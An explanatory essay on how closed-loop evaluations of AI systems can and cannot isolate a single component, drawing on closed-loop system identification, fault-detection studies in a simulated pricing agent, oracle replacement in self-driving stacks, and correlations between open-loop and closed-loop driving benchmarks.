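# What closed-loop evaluations of AI systems show about a single component

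## Components, loops and three kinds of claim

A closed-loop evaluation tests an AI system while its outputs affect its later inputs. Developers run such tests because many systems work this way in use. For example, a self-driving car's steering changes what its cameras record, and a software agent's commands change the files it later reads. People cite the results as evidence about a single component, such as the car's object detector or the agent's language model. Whether that inference is sound usually depends on how the test was designed.

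A household thermostat is one component of a loop. It reads the room temperature and switches the heating on below 20 degrees. The heating warms the room, which changes the thermostat's next reading. Suppose the room stays near 20 degrees all winter. That record depends on the thermostat, the boiler, the walls and the weather together. A good thermostat would produce it, but so would a sluggish one in a thick-walled house where the temperature hardly moves.

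A coding agent has the same structure. A language model receives a bug report and writes a command. The model runs inside a *harness* (also called a scaffold), the software that builds the model's context, runs its tools, handles errors and decides when to stop. The harness runs the command and adds the output to the *history*, the record of earlier turns, actions and results that the agent receives at its next step. If the model edits the wrong file at step three, its input at step four includes that edit.

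A *component* is one part of a system with its own inputs and outputs, such as a model, a module, or one agent in a team. In a *closed loop*, a component's outputs affect its own later inputs. A *loop result* is any score, rate or record from the whole system while the loop is running. An *open-loop test* uses fixed inputs that the component's outputs cannot change. In *Voice Agents* (2026), for example, a model that predicts when a caller will interrupt a spoken assistant reaches a macro-F1 of 0.826 on recorded phone calls. (F1 combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of cases caught, and 1 is perfect.) This score is relevant to deciding when the assistant should stop talking, but it doesn't measure what happens to the call afterwards.

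Several authors have concluded that evaluators should assess the whole system. Xia, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *An AI System Evaluation Framework for Advancing AI Safety*, point out that a good object-recognition model does not make a self-parking car safe, since the car must also manoeuvre precisely and avoid obstacles. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for behavioural tests of AI agents, treats the agent in its environment as the proper unit of analysis. That seems right for claims about the agent, but deciding which model to buy or which module to repair requires a claim about a single component.

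### A rule and the inputs it meets

The rule π(y | x) gives the probability that a component outputs y when it receives x. For a language model in an agent, x includes the history. *Isolated behaviour* is how a component responds to specified inputs when its outputs do not affect its later inputs, and π describes exactly that.

Now let the loop run. Let d(x) be the share of steps on which input x turns up, and let s(x, y) be the score for answering x with y. The average score per step is

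R = Σ d(x) · π(y | x) · s(x, y), summed over all inputs x and outputs y.

This formula depends on the component directly, through its responses π, and indirectly, through the input distribution d(x), because the component's earlier outputs helped to produce the inputs. Changing the component therefore changes both its responses and the inputs it receives. An open-loop test replaces d(x) with a fixed distribution q(x), so changing the component changes only its responses.

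Statements about "how good the component is" can mean three different things here, and each needs its own evidence.

A claim about *response* concerns π(y | x) for a given x, for example, that a model shown this failing test and this history edits the right file 80% of the time. The evidence for it must come from repeated trials on that input, or from loop records that contain the input often enough and show everything in it that matters. Loop records may contain some inputs too rarely. In *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh*, Zhu and Chang (2026) simulated a decision policy with 24 components under three levels of demand, giving 72 combinations, and declined to judge any that the policy visited too rarely. The first check excluded 17 combinations and the next excluded one more. They planted faults in the remaining 54. Their method reliably detected faults affecting 15% of a component's usual traffic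 in none of the 54, and faults affecting 95% in all of them. They chose the thresholds for this one simulator, so the counts would differ elsewhere. But the formula implies that faults affecting less traffic are harder to detect, because an input with d(x) near zero adds almost nothing to R, however badly the component handles it.

A claim about *average performance* concerns the mean score over a named set of inputs q, so it requires naming q and sampling from it. A loop result gives the average over d, the inputs that this component happened to produce in this system. A different component in the same loop would meet different inputs, so the two loop averages would compare the components on different inputs. The effective sample is also smaller than the number of steps. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, warns that a million packets from one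 simulated run amount to one experiment observed a million times, and the same is true of the steps in a single agent run.

A claim about *contribution* concerns how much R differs between the loop with this component and the loop with something else in its place. Supporting it requires results from both loops, or a trustworthy model of the missing one. The claim is incomplete unless the evaluator specifies the replacement and the rest of the system, because the difference may change with a different harness.

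### Two components with the same error rate

Take an agent that works through a long series of steps, each of them right or wrong. Component A errs 10% of the time after a correct step and 50% of the time after an error. Call its long-run error rate p. A share 1 − p of its steps come after a correct step and a share p come after an error, so

p = 0.1(1 − p) + 0.5p,

which gives 0.6p = 0.1 and p = 0.1/0.6, about 16.7%. Component B errs 16.7% of the time whatever came before. The two loop averages are equal.

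More data of the same kind will not distinguish A from B. A quantity is *identifiable* if unlimited data of the available kind would determine it uniquely. Let a be the error rate after a correct step and b the error rate after an error. Every pair with 5a + b = 1 produces an overall error rate of one in six. A and B both satisfy this equation, and so does a component that errs 20% of the time after a correct step and never after an error.

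The difference matters for all three claims. A fails three times as often as B when the history ends in an error. On a test set of clean histories, A has the lower error rate, at 10% against B's 16.7%, but if half the histories end in an error, A's rate rises to 30% and B's stays at 16.7%. Replacing A with B in the loop leaves the long-run error rate unchanged. If a harness repairs every mistake before the next step, however, A receives only clean histories and errs 10% of the time, so the same replacement makes the system worse. The result also depends on the score. On ten-step tasks that start from a clean history, A completes about 35% without an error (0.9 to the tenth power) and B about 16%.

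Step-by-step records can distinguish A from B. A's error rate is 10% after a correct step and 50% after a wrong one, while B's is 16.7% after either. But a hidden cause can produce the same records as A. Suppose that steps are either easy or hard, that the next step is hard 10% of the time after an easy step and 50% of the time after a hard one, and that nothing the component does affects this. Component C ignores the history, passes every easy step and fails every hard one, so its errors follow the same statistical pattern as A's. Even unlimited records would not distinguish A from C unless they also marked which steps were hard.

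Economists face this problem with employment histories. People who were out of work last year are more likely to be out of work this year, either because unemployment itself does damage or because the same people carry the same disadvantages from year to year. Heckman (1981), in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, called the first true state dependence and the second spurious, and illustrated them with urns. In one scheme, the first red ball that a person draws adds extra red balls to the urn, which stay until the next black draw. Component A corresponds to an urn that starts with one red and nine black balls and gains eight extra reds in this way, where red stands for an error. In another scheme, someone exchanges part of the urn's contents at random after each draw, whatever its colour. As with component C's errors, past draws help to predict the next one but don't affect it.

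Heckman found that past work did affect present work among married women, clearly so for those past the childbearing years. He also found that handling hidden differences between the women poorly greatly exaggerates this effect. That result required a statistical model of how the hidden differences behave over time, and such models remain hard to check. According to *Stochastic Potential Choices and Outcomes* (2026), correlated chance, true dependence and people who change over time all produce persistence, and which of these is at work still cannot be identified from data that contradict the standard assumptions.

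An experimenter who can edit the history can avoid this problem by picking steps at random and altering the last entry in the history to show either a correct step or an error, while leaving the task unchanged.

| Error rate | Component A | Component B | Component C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run average | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| In the records, after a correct step | 10% | 16.7% | 10% |
| In the records, after an error | 50% | 16.7% | 50% |
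| After the experimenter writes in a correct step | 10% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| After the experimenter writes in an error | 50% | 16.7% | 16.7% |

Only the last two rows distinguish A from C. Outside disturbances of the right kind can sometimes replace the experimenter's intervention. But the altered history has to resemble one that the component would really produce, or the test measures a response to something that never occurs in the loop. Component A's practical counterpart is a language model that reads its own earlier errors.

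### Four methods

*Ablation* means removing or disabling a component and measuring the change in the loop result. Krishnamachari lists the usual forms: taking one part out of the full system, adding parts one by one to a baseline, or swapping a part for a simpler one. All of them address contribution. However, removing a part may also remove other things. In *More Is Not Always Better*, Liu (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five harness parts (planning, tool use, memory, structured reasoning and reflection), mostly with small models. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several articles, combinations with tool use averaged an F1 of 0.204 and those without it 0.043. But as Liu acknowledges, the tool-use part also held the instruction for submitting an answer, so removing it took away that instruction as well as the search tools.

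*Oracle replacement* means swapping a component for a perfect version of itself and measuring the change in the loop result, which shows how much the component's mistakes worsen that result. *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) describes an early version that used people as the oracle. Crowdworkers corrected the output of each part of an image-captioning system, and the researchers fed the corrections back into the running system. Correcting the word detector improved the system by 18%, the language model by 3% and the final ranker by 27%, although the designers had expected the detector to matter more than the ranker. Some corrections made the captions worse. After workers removed a wrongly detected computer from one word list, the language model produced a caption about a person because it treated a teddy bear in glasses as improbable. The method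 covers only pipelines without loops. In a loop, the perfect outputs would also change every later input.

*Controlled probing* means giving the component inputs chosen by the experimenter instead of those the loop would produce, as with the altered histories in the table. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) sets out a fuller design for long agent runs, in which experimenters insert a false premise, an outdated response or a numerical error at a declared point, assign the insertions at random, and keep clean runs for comparison. Probing provides the most direct evidence about response but much less evidence about contribution, because the loop may rarely or never produce the chosen inputs.

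*Decomposition* means splitting a loop result into shares assigned to components, steps or causes. Liu used Shapley values, which credit each part with its average effect over all combinations of the other parts. Tool use received +0.177 and planning −0.029, and the five shares add up to the gap between the full agent and the bare model. Shapley values always add up this way, whatever the causes, and the averages include agents that nobody would build. A decomposition is more credible when someone tests it by acting on it. *When Errors Become Memories* (2026) splits the effect of an earlier error in a language model with long-term memory into shares for the stored memory, the follow-up questions and the interaction between them. The memory share was typically larger. Repairing the memory then reduced the effect more than repairing the questions alone, and repairing both removed nearly all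 of it.

### Masking and interaction

Masking is one of two difficulties that affect all of these methods. It occurs when a change in one component leaves the loop result unchanged because another part absorbs or ignores it. *NetAgent* (Fu, Song and Gao, 2026) describes an agent for analysing network traffic in which a decision maker, a planner and an executor each run on GPT-5.5. When a much weaker model, Qwen3.5-9B, ran the executor instead, F1 on detecting web attacks fell by only 0.06 points out of 100. The system's failure recovery kept correcting the weaker model's errors, which increased the amount of generated code 4.9 times, so the F1 score alone would make the two models look equally good at the job. F1 fell by 8.22 points when the weaker model was the planner and by 17.54 when it was the decision maker.

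*Interaction* is the extent to which the effect of changing one component depends on the state of another. When Fu and colleagues removed the agent's store of attack knowledge, the agent lost 5.39 points if it still had its trained classifiers and 68.94 if it did not, so no single figure measures the store's contribution. The effects of their model swaps also do not add up. Using the weak model in one role at a time produced three losses that sum to 25.82 points, but using it in all three roles at once produced a loss of 22.50.

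Interaction can even reverse the sign of a component's effect. In Liu's experiments, adding reflection to tool use lowered F1 by 0.072 with an 8-billion-parameter model and raised it by 0.072 with a 70-billion-parameter one. Ten repetitions support the loss, but the gain comes from a single run, and with the stronger Claude Haiku 4.5 the tested combinations scored almost the same. On the 8-billion-parameter model, the sum of the components' separate effects also accounts for 92% of the variation among the 32 combinations, probably because tool use outweighs the other components. Interaction may therefore be modest in a given system, but finding out requires testing components in combination rather than changing one at a time, and each additional component doubles the number of combinations.

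Chance can also look like interaction between parts. *An Evidence-Grounded Multi-Agent System for High-Level Bio-Robot Design* (2026) reports that the effects of removing parts one at a time did not add up, and lists interaction, partial compensation and noise from rerunning the language model as possible reasons. The reruns had no fixed random seed, so even the complete system's scores varied from one comparison to the next.

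## A controlled process: when loop data identify one part

Control engineers often have to work out how one part of a system responds to its inputs while the whole system runs under feedback, a task they call *closed-loop identification*. Boroujeni, Meroi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Neural Identification of Feedback-Stabilized Nonlinear Systems* that drones need a controller to fly safely and living organisms regulate themselves, so separating such systems from their controllers is often infeasible or too expensive. The theory is exact for linear systems, in which doubling every input doubles every output. AI components are rarely linear, but the linear case shows which conditions make a component identifiable from loop data and what happens without them.

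The standard model has two equations:

y = Gu + v

u = r − Cy

In a heated room, for example, the input u is the heating power and the output y is the temperature, both measured as deviations from their usual levels. The component is the room, and G is the number of degrees it warms per unit of heating. The noise v covers everything else that warms or cools the room, such as sunshine. The controller cuts the heating by C units for each degree above the usual temperature. The outside signal r is any change someone makes to the heating for reasons unrelated to the weather or the temperature. An analyst wants to find G from records of the loop.

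### Regressing the output on the input

Suppose that everything responds at once, so that time plays no role. Substituting each equation into the other gives

y = (Gr + v)/(1 + GC) and u = (r − Cv)/(1 + GC).

The input therefore contains the noise, with its sign reversed. On a sunny day the room is warmer and the controller cuts the heating, so the records show high temperatures alongside low heating. A regression of y on u divides their covariance by the variance of u. If R is the variance of r, V is the variance of v, and the two are uncorrelated, the factor 1 + GC cancels and unlimited data give

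estimate = (G·R − C·V)/(R + C²·V).

Let G = 2, C = 0.5 and V = 1. The result depends heavily on how much outside variation the records contain.

| Variance of the outside signal, R | Regression of y on u | Estimate using r as an instrument |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | undefined |
| 0.25 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 2 |
| 100 | 1.99 | 2 |

With no outside signal, every recorded pair satisfies u = −Cy exactly, so the regression returns −1/C, or −2. The analyst has measured the inverse of the controller and learned nothing about the room. Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström (1976), in *Identification of Processes in Closed Loop*, describe this failure for methods based on correlations and frequency spectra. More records would not help, because any value of G would produce the same data with a suitable amount of noise. At R = 0.25, the analyst would conclude that heating has no effect on temperature.

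The formula is a weighted average of the right answer, G, and the inverted controller, −1/C. The weights, R and C²V, are proportional to the input variation from the outside signal and from the feedback, respectively. At R = 1, the outside signal supplies 80% of the variation, so the formula gives 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × (−2) = 1.2. Enqvist shows in *Modeling and Learning for Dynamical Systems* that the same mixing occurs at each frequency when the signals vary over time.

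The last column of the table uses r as an *instrument*, a variable that changes the input and has no other connection to the output. The analyst compares how y and u each move with r:

Cov(y, r)/Cov(u, r) = [GR/(1 + GC)]/[R/(1 + GC)] = G.

In the example, raising r by one unit raises the heating by 0.5 and the temperature by 1, so the ratio of temperature change to heating change is 2. The noise drops out because it is unrelated to r. Randomisation is the most reliable way to get such a signal, as when a hospital withholds a risk model's predictions for patients chosen at random. The result is exact only with unlimited data. The estimate divides by a measured quantity, which may be close to zero if r is weak. Abdalmoaty and Smith (2024), in *Small Noise Analysis of Non-Parametric Closed-Loop Identification*, note that such estimates can have infinite variance in finite samples.

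### Direct, indirect and joint methods

Engineers usually sort the available methods into three families, which differ in what the analyst has to know.

The *direct* method ignores the feedback and fits a model of both the component and the noise to u and y. To see why the noise matters, suppose the controller reacts one step late, so that today's heating depends on yesterday's temperature. Today's heating then contains yesterday's noise but not today's. If the noise is independent from day to day, the simple regression returns G even without an outside signal, provided GC is below 1 (otherwise the delayed loop is unstable). But if sunny days tend to follow sunny days, yesterday's noise predicts today's and the bias returns. With enough outside variation in the records, the analyst can remove the bias by correctly modelling how the noise persists.

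Enqvist took 10,000 samples from a simple loop and got a biased estimate from a model with the right structure for the component but a simplified one for the noise. With the right structure for the noise as well, the same data gave an accurate estimate. When the noise model is right, the direct method is also the most accurate of the three, and it works with any controller, known or unknown. Boroujeni and colleagues object that real disturbances are often too complex to model precisely, and then even infinite data may not recover the component. According to Enqvist's formula, the bias is small if feedback supplies little of the input's variation or if the noise is weak relative to the input.

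The *indirect* method requires a measured outside signal and a known controller. The analyst first estimates the response of y to r, which is T = G/(1 + GC), and then solves for the component:

G = T/(1 − CT).

In the example T = 1, so G = 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2. Since r is independent of the noise, the first step is an ordinary open-loop problem and doesn't need a correct noise model. But an error in C causes an error in G. An analyst who believed C was 0.6 would compute G = 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5. Real controllers also depart from their specifications, for example when a heater reaches its maximum power, and Enqvist lists this among the method's weaknesses.

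The *joint input-output* method treats u and y as two outputs of a system driven by r. The analyst estimates both responses, here 0.5 and 1, and divides one by the other, which gives the instrument estimate again. Because this doesn't require knowing the controller, *A Dual System-Level Parameterization for Identification from Closed-Loop Data* (Srivastava, Yin and colleagues, 2023) presents the method as the extension of the indirect method to unknown controllers. In one common version, the analyst predicts the input from r and then regresses the output on the predicted input. Most versions need a measured outside signal, and their estimates typically vary more from sample to sample than those of a direct method with a good noise model.

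For AI systems, the joint method seems the most promising of the three in principle. Nobody has a correct noise model for a chatbot's users or a coding agent's tools, and few evaluators could write down the rest of the loop as a known controller. But evaluators can often randomise something.

Many of these systems also have more than two parts. *Identification in Dynamic Networks* (Van den Hof, Dankers and Weerts, 2017) extends the methods to a single module inside a network of loops. In the paper's example, the target module leads from signal 1 to signal 2, and signals 3, 6 and 7 also feed into signal 2. The direct method requires measuring all of them. Signal 7 also influences signal 3, so omitting it would leave a *confounder*, an unmeasured cause of both an input and the output. Signal 7 can stay unmeasured if the analyst uses only the variation that comes from outside signals. The paper's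 direct method also assumes that the disturbances at different points of the network are uncorrelated. This assumption probably fails often for AI agents, because one hard task can cause errors in several modules at once.

All of these guarantees apply to linear systems. *Neural Closed-Loop Identification of Nonlinear Systems with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (Meroi, Boroujeni and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of the indirect method in which a neural network represents a nonlinear component. In the paper's experiments, this version outperformed direct methods when the outside signal was weak and feedback correlated the input with the noise. But the paper's argument that the estimate approaches the true component as data increase covers only the linear case. A nonlinear component also has no single G, so an estimate from small disturbances may not describe its response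 to large ones.

### Managing without an outside signal

Sometimes nobody can add an outside signal. Gustavsson and colleagues showed that changing the controller can serve instead. Suppose that the room now holds some of its heat from one step to the next:

y(t) = a·y(t−1) + b·u(t−1) + e(t),

where a = 0.8, b = 1 and the noise e is independent at each step. If the controller always sets u = −0.5y, the equation reduces to y(t) = 0.3·y(t−1) + e(t), and the records determine only that a − 0.5b = 0.3. The true pair fits, but so does a = 0.3 with b = 0, a room that heating cannot warm. Knowing that the controller uses 0.5 is no help.

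If the controller switches to u = −0.2y for part of the experiment, the records from that period give a − 0.2b = 0.6. Subtracting one equation from the other gives 0.3b = 0.3, so b = 1 and a = 0.8. Two settings are enough here because each imposes a different relation between the component's input and its past output.

A delay can have the same effect. If the controller responds to the previous temperature, with u(t) = −0.5·y(t−1), the loop follows y(t) = 0.8·y(t−1) − 0.5·y(t−2) + e(t). The records now determine two coefficients, one for each unknown. This works only if the room itself does not respond to the temperature two steps back, since that response would be indistinguishable from the controller's. As Gustavsson and colleagues stress, data from a loop with a fixed, linear and noise-free controller cannot test this assumption, so it has to come from prior knowledge of the component.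 Such knowledge is reasonable to expect for a room or a chemical reactor, but much harder to supply for a language model that reads a long history.

### Why good feedback makes a component hard to measure

Even an identifiable component may be practically impossible to measure. Suppose that someone sets a target temperature r* and the controller acts on the gap, so that u = C(r* − y). This is the same loop with r = C·r*. Leaving out the noise, the temperature follows the target as

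y = [GC/(1 + GC)]·r*.

With C = 10 and G = 10, the fraction is 100/101, or 0.990. Making the component twice as strong (G = 20) raises the fraction to 200/201, or 0.995, so the loop result changes by only about half a percent.

Differentiating the fraction shows that a small percentage change in G changes the loop response by 1/(1 + GC) times that percentage. Engineers call this factor the *sensitivity*. At G = 10 it is 1/101, so a 1% change in G changes the response by about 0.01%. Controllers are deliberately designed this way. *Requirements*, by Bernhardsson and Åström, lists insensitivity to variations in the process among the things a controller should achieve. A room that stays close to its target is therefore good evidence that GC is large but very poor evidence about G. Masking also occurs in systems not designed for it, as when a car's planner compensates for its detector's mistakes.

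The change is still visible in the input record. The heating per unit of target is C/(1 + GC), which falls from 0.099 to 0.050 when G doubles. Dividing the output response by the input response gives G, which is 10 in the first case and 20 in the second. An evaluator who logs only the final score loses this information, and would do better to record how much work the rest of the system did. The network-traffic agent, for example, generated more code when it ran on a weaker executor.

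Measurement error makes matters worse. In the indirect method G = T/(1 − CT), so a small error in T produces an error in G that is larger by the factor

dG/dT = 1/(1 − CT)² = (1 + GC)².

The last step uses 1 − CT = 1/(1 + GC). The factor is 4 in the first example and 101², or 10,201, when G = C = 10. In the второй case, the true value of T is 0.0990, and an analyst who measured 0.0995 would compute a G of 19.9, almost twice the true value. If the analyst measured 0.1, the calculation would require dividing by zero.

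Feedback also shrinks the noise in the output by a factor of 1 + GC, which offsets part of this. For the same noise and the same outside signal, the error in G is still 1 + GC times as large as in an open-loop test, so accuracy is poor wherever control is good. If 1 + GC is 101, matching the open-loop accuracy would take about 10,000 times as much data. Abdalmoaty and Smith derive the general version and find roughly the same loss of accuracy for the direct method.

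Gustavsson and colleagues think that such comparisons are partly unfair to closed-loop experiments. In practice, the limit on an experiment is often how far the output may vary without harming safety or product quality. A loop that suppresses disturbances by a factor of 101 can take an outside signal 101 times as large for the same swings in temperature, which cancels the loss. For a simple process with a cap on output variance, they found that the best experiment combines feedback with an outside signal or switches between two controllers, and that open-loop experiments do worse except in a special case. Their rule of thumb is to suppress the output's variation as far as possible and then add outside disturbance up to the permitted limit. Following this rule requires disturbing the system heavily, which few operators would allow on a product with real users.

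### Components that the loop rarely uses

The outside signal must also vary enough. In *Closed-Loop Identification of Stabilized Models Using Dual Input-Output Parameterization*, Chen, Srivastava and colleagues (2023) require it to be uncorrelated with the noise and *persistently exciting*, which roughly means that it exercises every aspect of the response that the model contains. For a linear component, a modest variety of inputs is enough, because its behaviour on those inputs determines its behaviour on all others. But a learned policy may act well in one situation and badly in another, so the evaluator needs data from each.

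The simulated policy with 24 components shows how this requirement applies to an AI evaluation. In *When Are Aggregate Agent Traces Diagnosable?*, Zhu and Chang (2026) describe it as a hotel-pricing agent. They divided the agent's possible situations into four time periods, two inventory levels and three market states, and treated the pricing rule for each of the 24 combinations as a component. They fitted the policy separately to each of the three levels of demand, and the evaluator saw only summary records of the agent's behaviour.

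Zhu and Chang ran the policy without faults in 15 batches of 160 simulated episodes to decide which components it had used often enough to judge. Each case was one component at one level of demand. A case passed if its support count, which measures how much data a batch held on the component, reached 12 in at least 14 batches, and 55 of the 72 cases did. A further check paired these batches with a new set of runs and required enough data on both sides of the same pair, again in 14 of 15, because the batches with enough data on one side might not have matched those on the other. One more case failed this check, and the evaluator abstained on all 18 failed cases instead of recording "no fault found".

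The planted faults moved the agent's price by one step in some of a component's states. To measure how much a fault could matter, Zhu and Chang used *affected traffic*:

τ = (fault-free visits to the changed states)/(fault-free visits to the whole component).

A fault can change nine of a component's ten states and still have τ = 0 if the policy only enters the tenth. The researchers chose the changed states either uniformly at random or with a preference for states the policy visits often, and counted how many of the 54 admitted cases gave a stable signal.

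| Target share of traffic affected | Detected, states chosen uniformly | Detected, busy states preferred |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 17 | 13 |
| 50% | 37 | 35 |
| 75% | 52 | 49 |
| 95% | 54 | 54 |

Affected traffic predicted detection better than the share of states changed did, with 29% lower prediction error (log loss). This is partly built into the method, because one of its two signals is the average difference between the agent's actions in the two sets of runs, and changes in rarely visited states barely move that average. But the result is a useful warning for anyone who plants faults in a system and reports how many the evaluation caught, since the size of an edit may have little to do with its chance of being detected.

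The study's evidence on false alarms is thin. When the researchers compared one fault-free run with another, none of the 20 components that passed the checks gave a stable signal. With so few components, this shows with 95% confidence only that the false-alarm rate is below 13.9%. That met the 20% limit the researchers had set in advance, but a single false alarm would have raised the bound to 21.6% and failed the test. The researchers rightly based the bound on the number of components rather than on the more than three million episodes they simulated.

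A separate detector, meant to notice when conditions have changed, raised many more alarms. Zhu and Chang had set it up on data from the middle level of demand. On fault-free data it raised an alarm in none of 15 batches at that level, in all 15 at the lower level and in 14 of 15 at the higher one. These 29 alarms in 45 batches were responses to a real change, though not to a fault, so 64% shouldn't be read as the detector's false-alarm rate. Because the policy was different at each level of demand, the alarms may reflect its adjusted prices as well as the new customers. A change in the loop's records doesn't show that a component has broken, and the researchers use such an alarm only as a reason to collect new reference data.

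The study also does not show that loop records can reveal which component is at fault. An earlier stage of the project tried to show this, and Zhu and Chang (2026) explain in *A Verifier Can Leak the Answer* why they withdrew the claim. They had compared an exact search for the faulty components with a simpler one. Both gave identical answers in all 12 test scenarios and found exactly the planted faults in nine. An audit then found that some of the tests gave away the faulty component. One kind of probe altered a single component and then tested that same component, so any response pointed to it. After the program applied these forced conclusions, nothing was left for either search to determine in any of the nine audited cases. The final experiment therefore omits the search and tests only whether a planted fault leaves a stable signal.

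The researchers fixed their thresholds before the final run, but the values are specific to this simulator and its artificial faults. The rule of abstaining where the loop did not exercise a component should transfer much better to other systems because, as in the regression with R = 0, records without variation in the relevant inputs are compatible with almost any behaviour.

However, abstaining left four of the 24 components without a verdict at any level of demand, and Zhu and Chang warn that these gaps may involve rare conditions and affect the users who meet them. Similarly, ordinary driving seldom exercises a car's emergency braking. An evaluator would need controlled probing to judge such a component.

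## Self-driving software and a portfolio agent: replacing one module with a perfect one

Oracle replacement requires a perfect version of a module, which is rarely available for a real system, but a simulator can often supply one because it records the true state of its world. Researchers have used the method on self-driving software and on an agent that manages a simulated investment portfolio. In both cases the result depended heavily on the other modules and on what counted as a correct answer.

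### The driving stack and its score

*MoDitector* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical driving system as having four modules. Perception turns camera and laser data into boxes around nearby vehicles and pedestrians. Prediction estimates where those objects will move, planning chooses a path for the car, and control converts the path into steering, throttle and braking.

Most of the driving results below come from CARLA, an open-source simulator, where the usual score for a drive is

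driving score = percentage of the route completed × product of the penalties.

Each infraction multiplies the score by a factor below 1. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists the factors for Bench2Drive, a benchmark of 220 short CARLA routes. They include 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. A car that completes 80% of a route, hits one vehicle and runs one red light scores 80 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 33.6.

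Developers also test modules separately on recorded inputs, but a module's own score can be a poor guide to the closed-loop result. Wang, Cheng and colleagues took 100 simulated drives that had gone well and added random errors to one module's output. When they distorted the perception module's bounding boxes by up to 10%, about 3% of the drives failed. When they raised the limit to 50%, only 19% failed. Errors of up to half a metre in the predicted paths of other vehicles caused failures in 17% of drives. In most drives, the rest of the system masked the errors. For instance, a detector can misplace a distant vehicle without affecting the drive if that vehicle never comes near the car's path.

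Conversely, a perception error can barely lower the detection score and still cause a crash. Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023) searched for such errors in *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*. Their program hid one vehicle from the planner long enough to cause a collision, then restored as much of the correct detection as it could while the collision still occurred. It found these errors for two planners, across five driving scenarios. A high detection score therefore cannot rule out a dangerous detector, but the errors are rare by construction, so they don't show that detection scores are useless.

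### Why small errors compound

An open-loop test of a planner uses situations from the logs of a human driver or another expert, who rarely drifts towards the kerb. If the planner steers slightly wrong, it drifts and must then act in a situation that the logs may not contain. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that open-loop distance errors often fail to measure how well a planner recovers from its own mistakes.

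A result by Ross and Bagnell from 2010 puts a limit on the damage for planners that learn by copying an expert, a method called *behaviour cloning*. Let a drive last H steps, each worth at most one point. Suppose that, in the states the expert visits, the planner chooses a different action from the expert with probability ε at each step. Until its first mistake the planner follows the expert's path, so ε is the right error rate. A mistake at step t can then cost the points for that step and for all later ones, H − t + 1 in total. The expected loss is therefore at most

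εH + ε(H − 1) + … + ε = εH(H + 1)/2,

which grows with the square of H. With ε = 0.001, the planner could lose about 5 points out of 100 on a drive of 100 steps and about 20 out of 200 on a drive twice as long. An open-loop test would report an error rate of 0.1% in both cases.

Ross and Bagnell also showed that quadratic growth is unavoidable for behaviour cloning in the worst case, according to *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021). In that case a single mistake ruins the rest of the drive, and *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) attributes the squared term to this inability to get back on track. If the car instead returned to the expert's path within k steps, each mistake would lose at most k points and the total loss would be roughly εHk, or half a point for k = 5 on the shorter drive. *Is Behavior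 Cloning All You Need?* (2024) also ties the quadratic dependence to rewards that accumulate at every step. If the whole drive were worth a single point, the same argument would give a loss of at most εH.

The derivation also treats every action as either right or wrong, which does not suit a continuous action such as a steering angle. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) discusses an earlier proof that, for some simple classes of planner that learn continuous actions, the loss can grow exponentially with H. It then shows that the loss grows only linearly if the learner meets a suitable condition and the system is stable, meaning that small deviations die out. Two planners with the same open-loop error can therefore perform very differently in closed loop, just as components A and B had the same average but responded differently to an earlier error.

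### Eight systems on two benchmarks

NAVSIM is a newer kind of open-loop benchmark that does more than measure the distance between a planned path and the recorded one. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *iPad*, explain that it simulates the car following its plan for four seconds while the other vehicles keep to their recorded paths. The score is

collision score × road score × (5 × time-to-collision + 2 × comfort + 5 × progress)/12.

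The first two terms reward avoiding at-fault collisions and staying within the drivable area. The car never replans from a position it has reached by itself, and no other driver reacts to it.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues collected published results for systems tested on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive and found eight complete pairs.

| System | NAVSIM score | Progress | Collision score | Bench2Drive driving score |
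|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 83.4 | 78.8 | 97.8 | 45.8 |
| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 | 78.7 | 98.3 | 60.0 |
| WoTE | 88.3 | 81.9 | 98.5 | 61.7 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 81.8 | 98.1 | 73.9 |
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 82.3 | 98.3 | 76.2 |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 84.3 | 99.5 | 66.8 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 88.6 | 98.5 | 89.2 |
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 91.3 | 98.6 | 83.0 |

The rank correlation with the closed-loop driving score is 0.90 for the overall NAVSIM score, 0.83 for progress and 0.45 for the collision score. The older distance error did much worse, with a correlation of −0.36 among seven systems. The negative sign is in the right direction because a smaller error is better, but the correlation is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

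The result for the overall score is encouraging, but eight systems cannot establish much about its parts. A standard approximation gives 95% intervals of about 0.3 to 0.97 for the progress correlation and −0.4 to 0.9 for the collision correlation. Leaving out SafeDrive raises the collision correlation from 0.45 to 0.67. The collision scores also lie within 1.7 points of one another, so there is little variation to correlate with. Wang, Jiang and colleagues propose a simpler formula that multiplies the collision, road and progress scores, and its correlation is also 0.90. Adding the road and progress scores gives 0.90 too, which suggests that the sample is too small to choose between formulas. Closed-loop scores can also vary by about 5 points between runs of the same system, which is more than the gap between some neighbours in the table.

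SafeDrive shows the clearest mismatch, with the best collision, road and time-to-collision scores but only third place on NAVSIM and fifth in the loop. Wang, Jiang and colleagues attribute this to overcautious driving, which incurs penalties for slowness. That looks doubtful, because the driving scores in the table come from a version of Bench2Drive that reports slow driving separately and allows more time. SafeDrive also makes more progress on NAVSIM than Hydra-NeXt and VADv2, both of which beat it in the loop. The choice of version also affects the scores. Hydra-NeXt gets 73.9 on the version used in the table and 65.9 on the one that penalises slowness.

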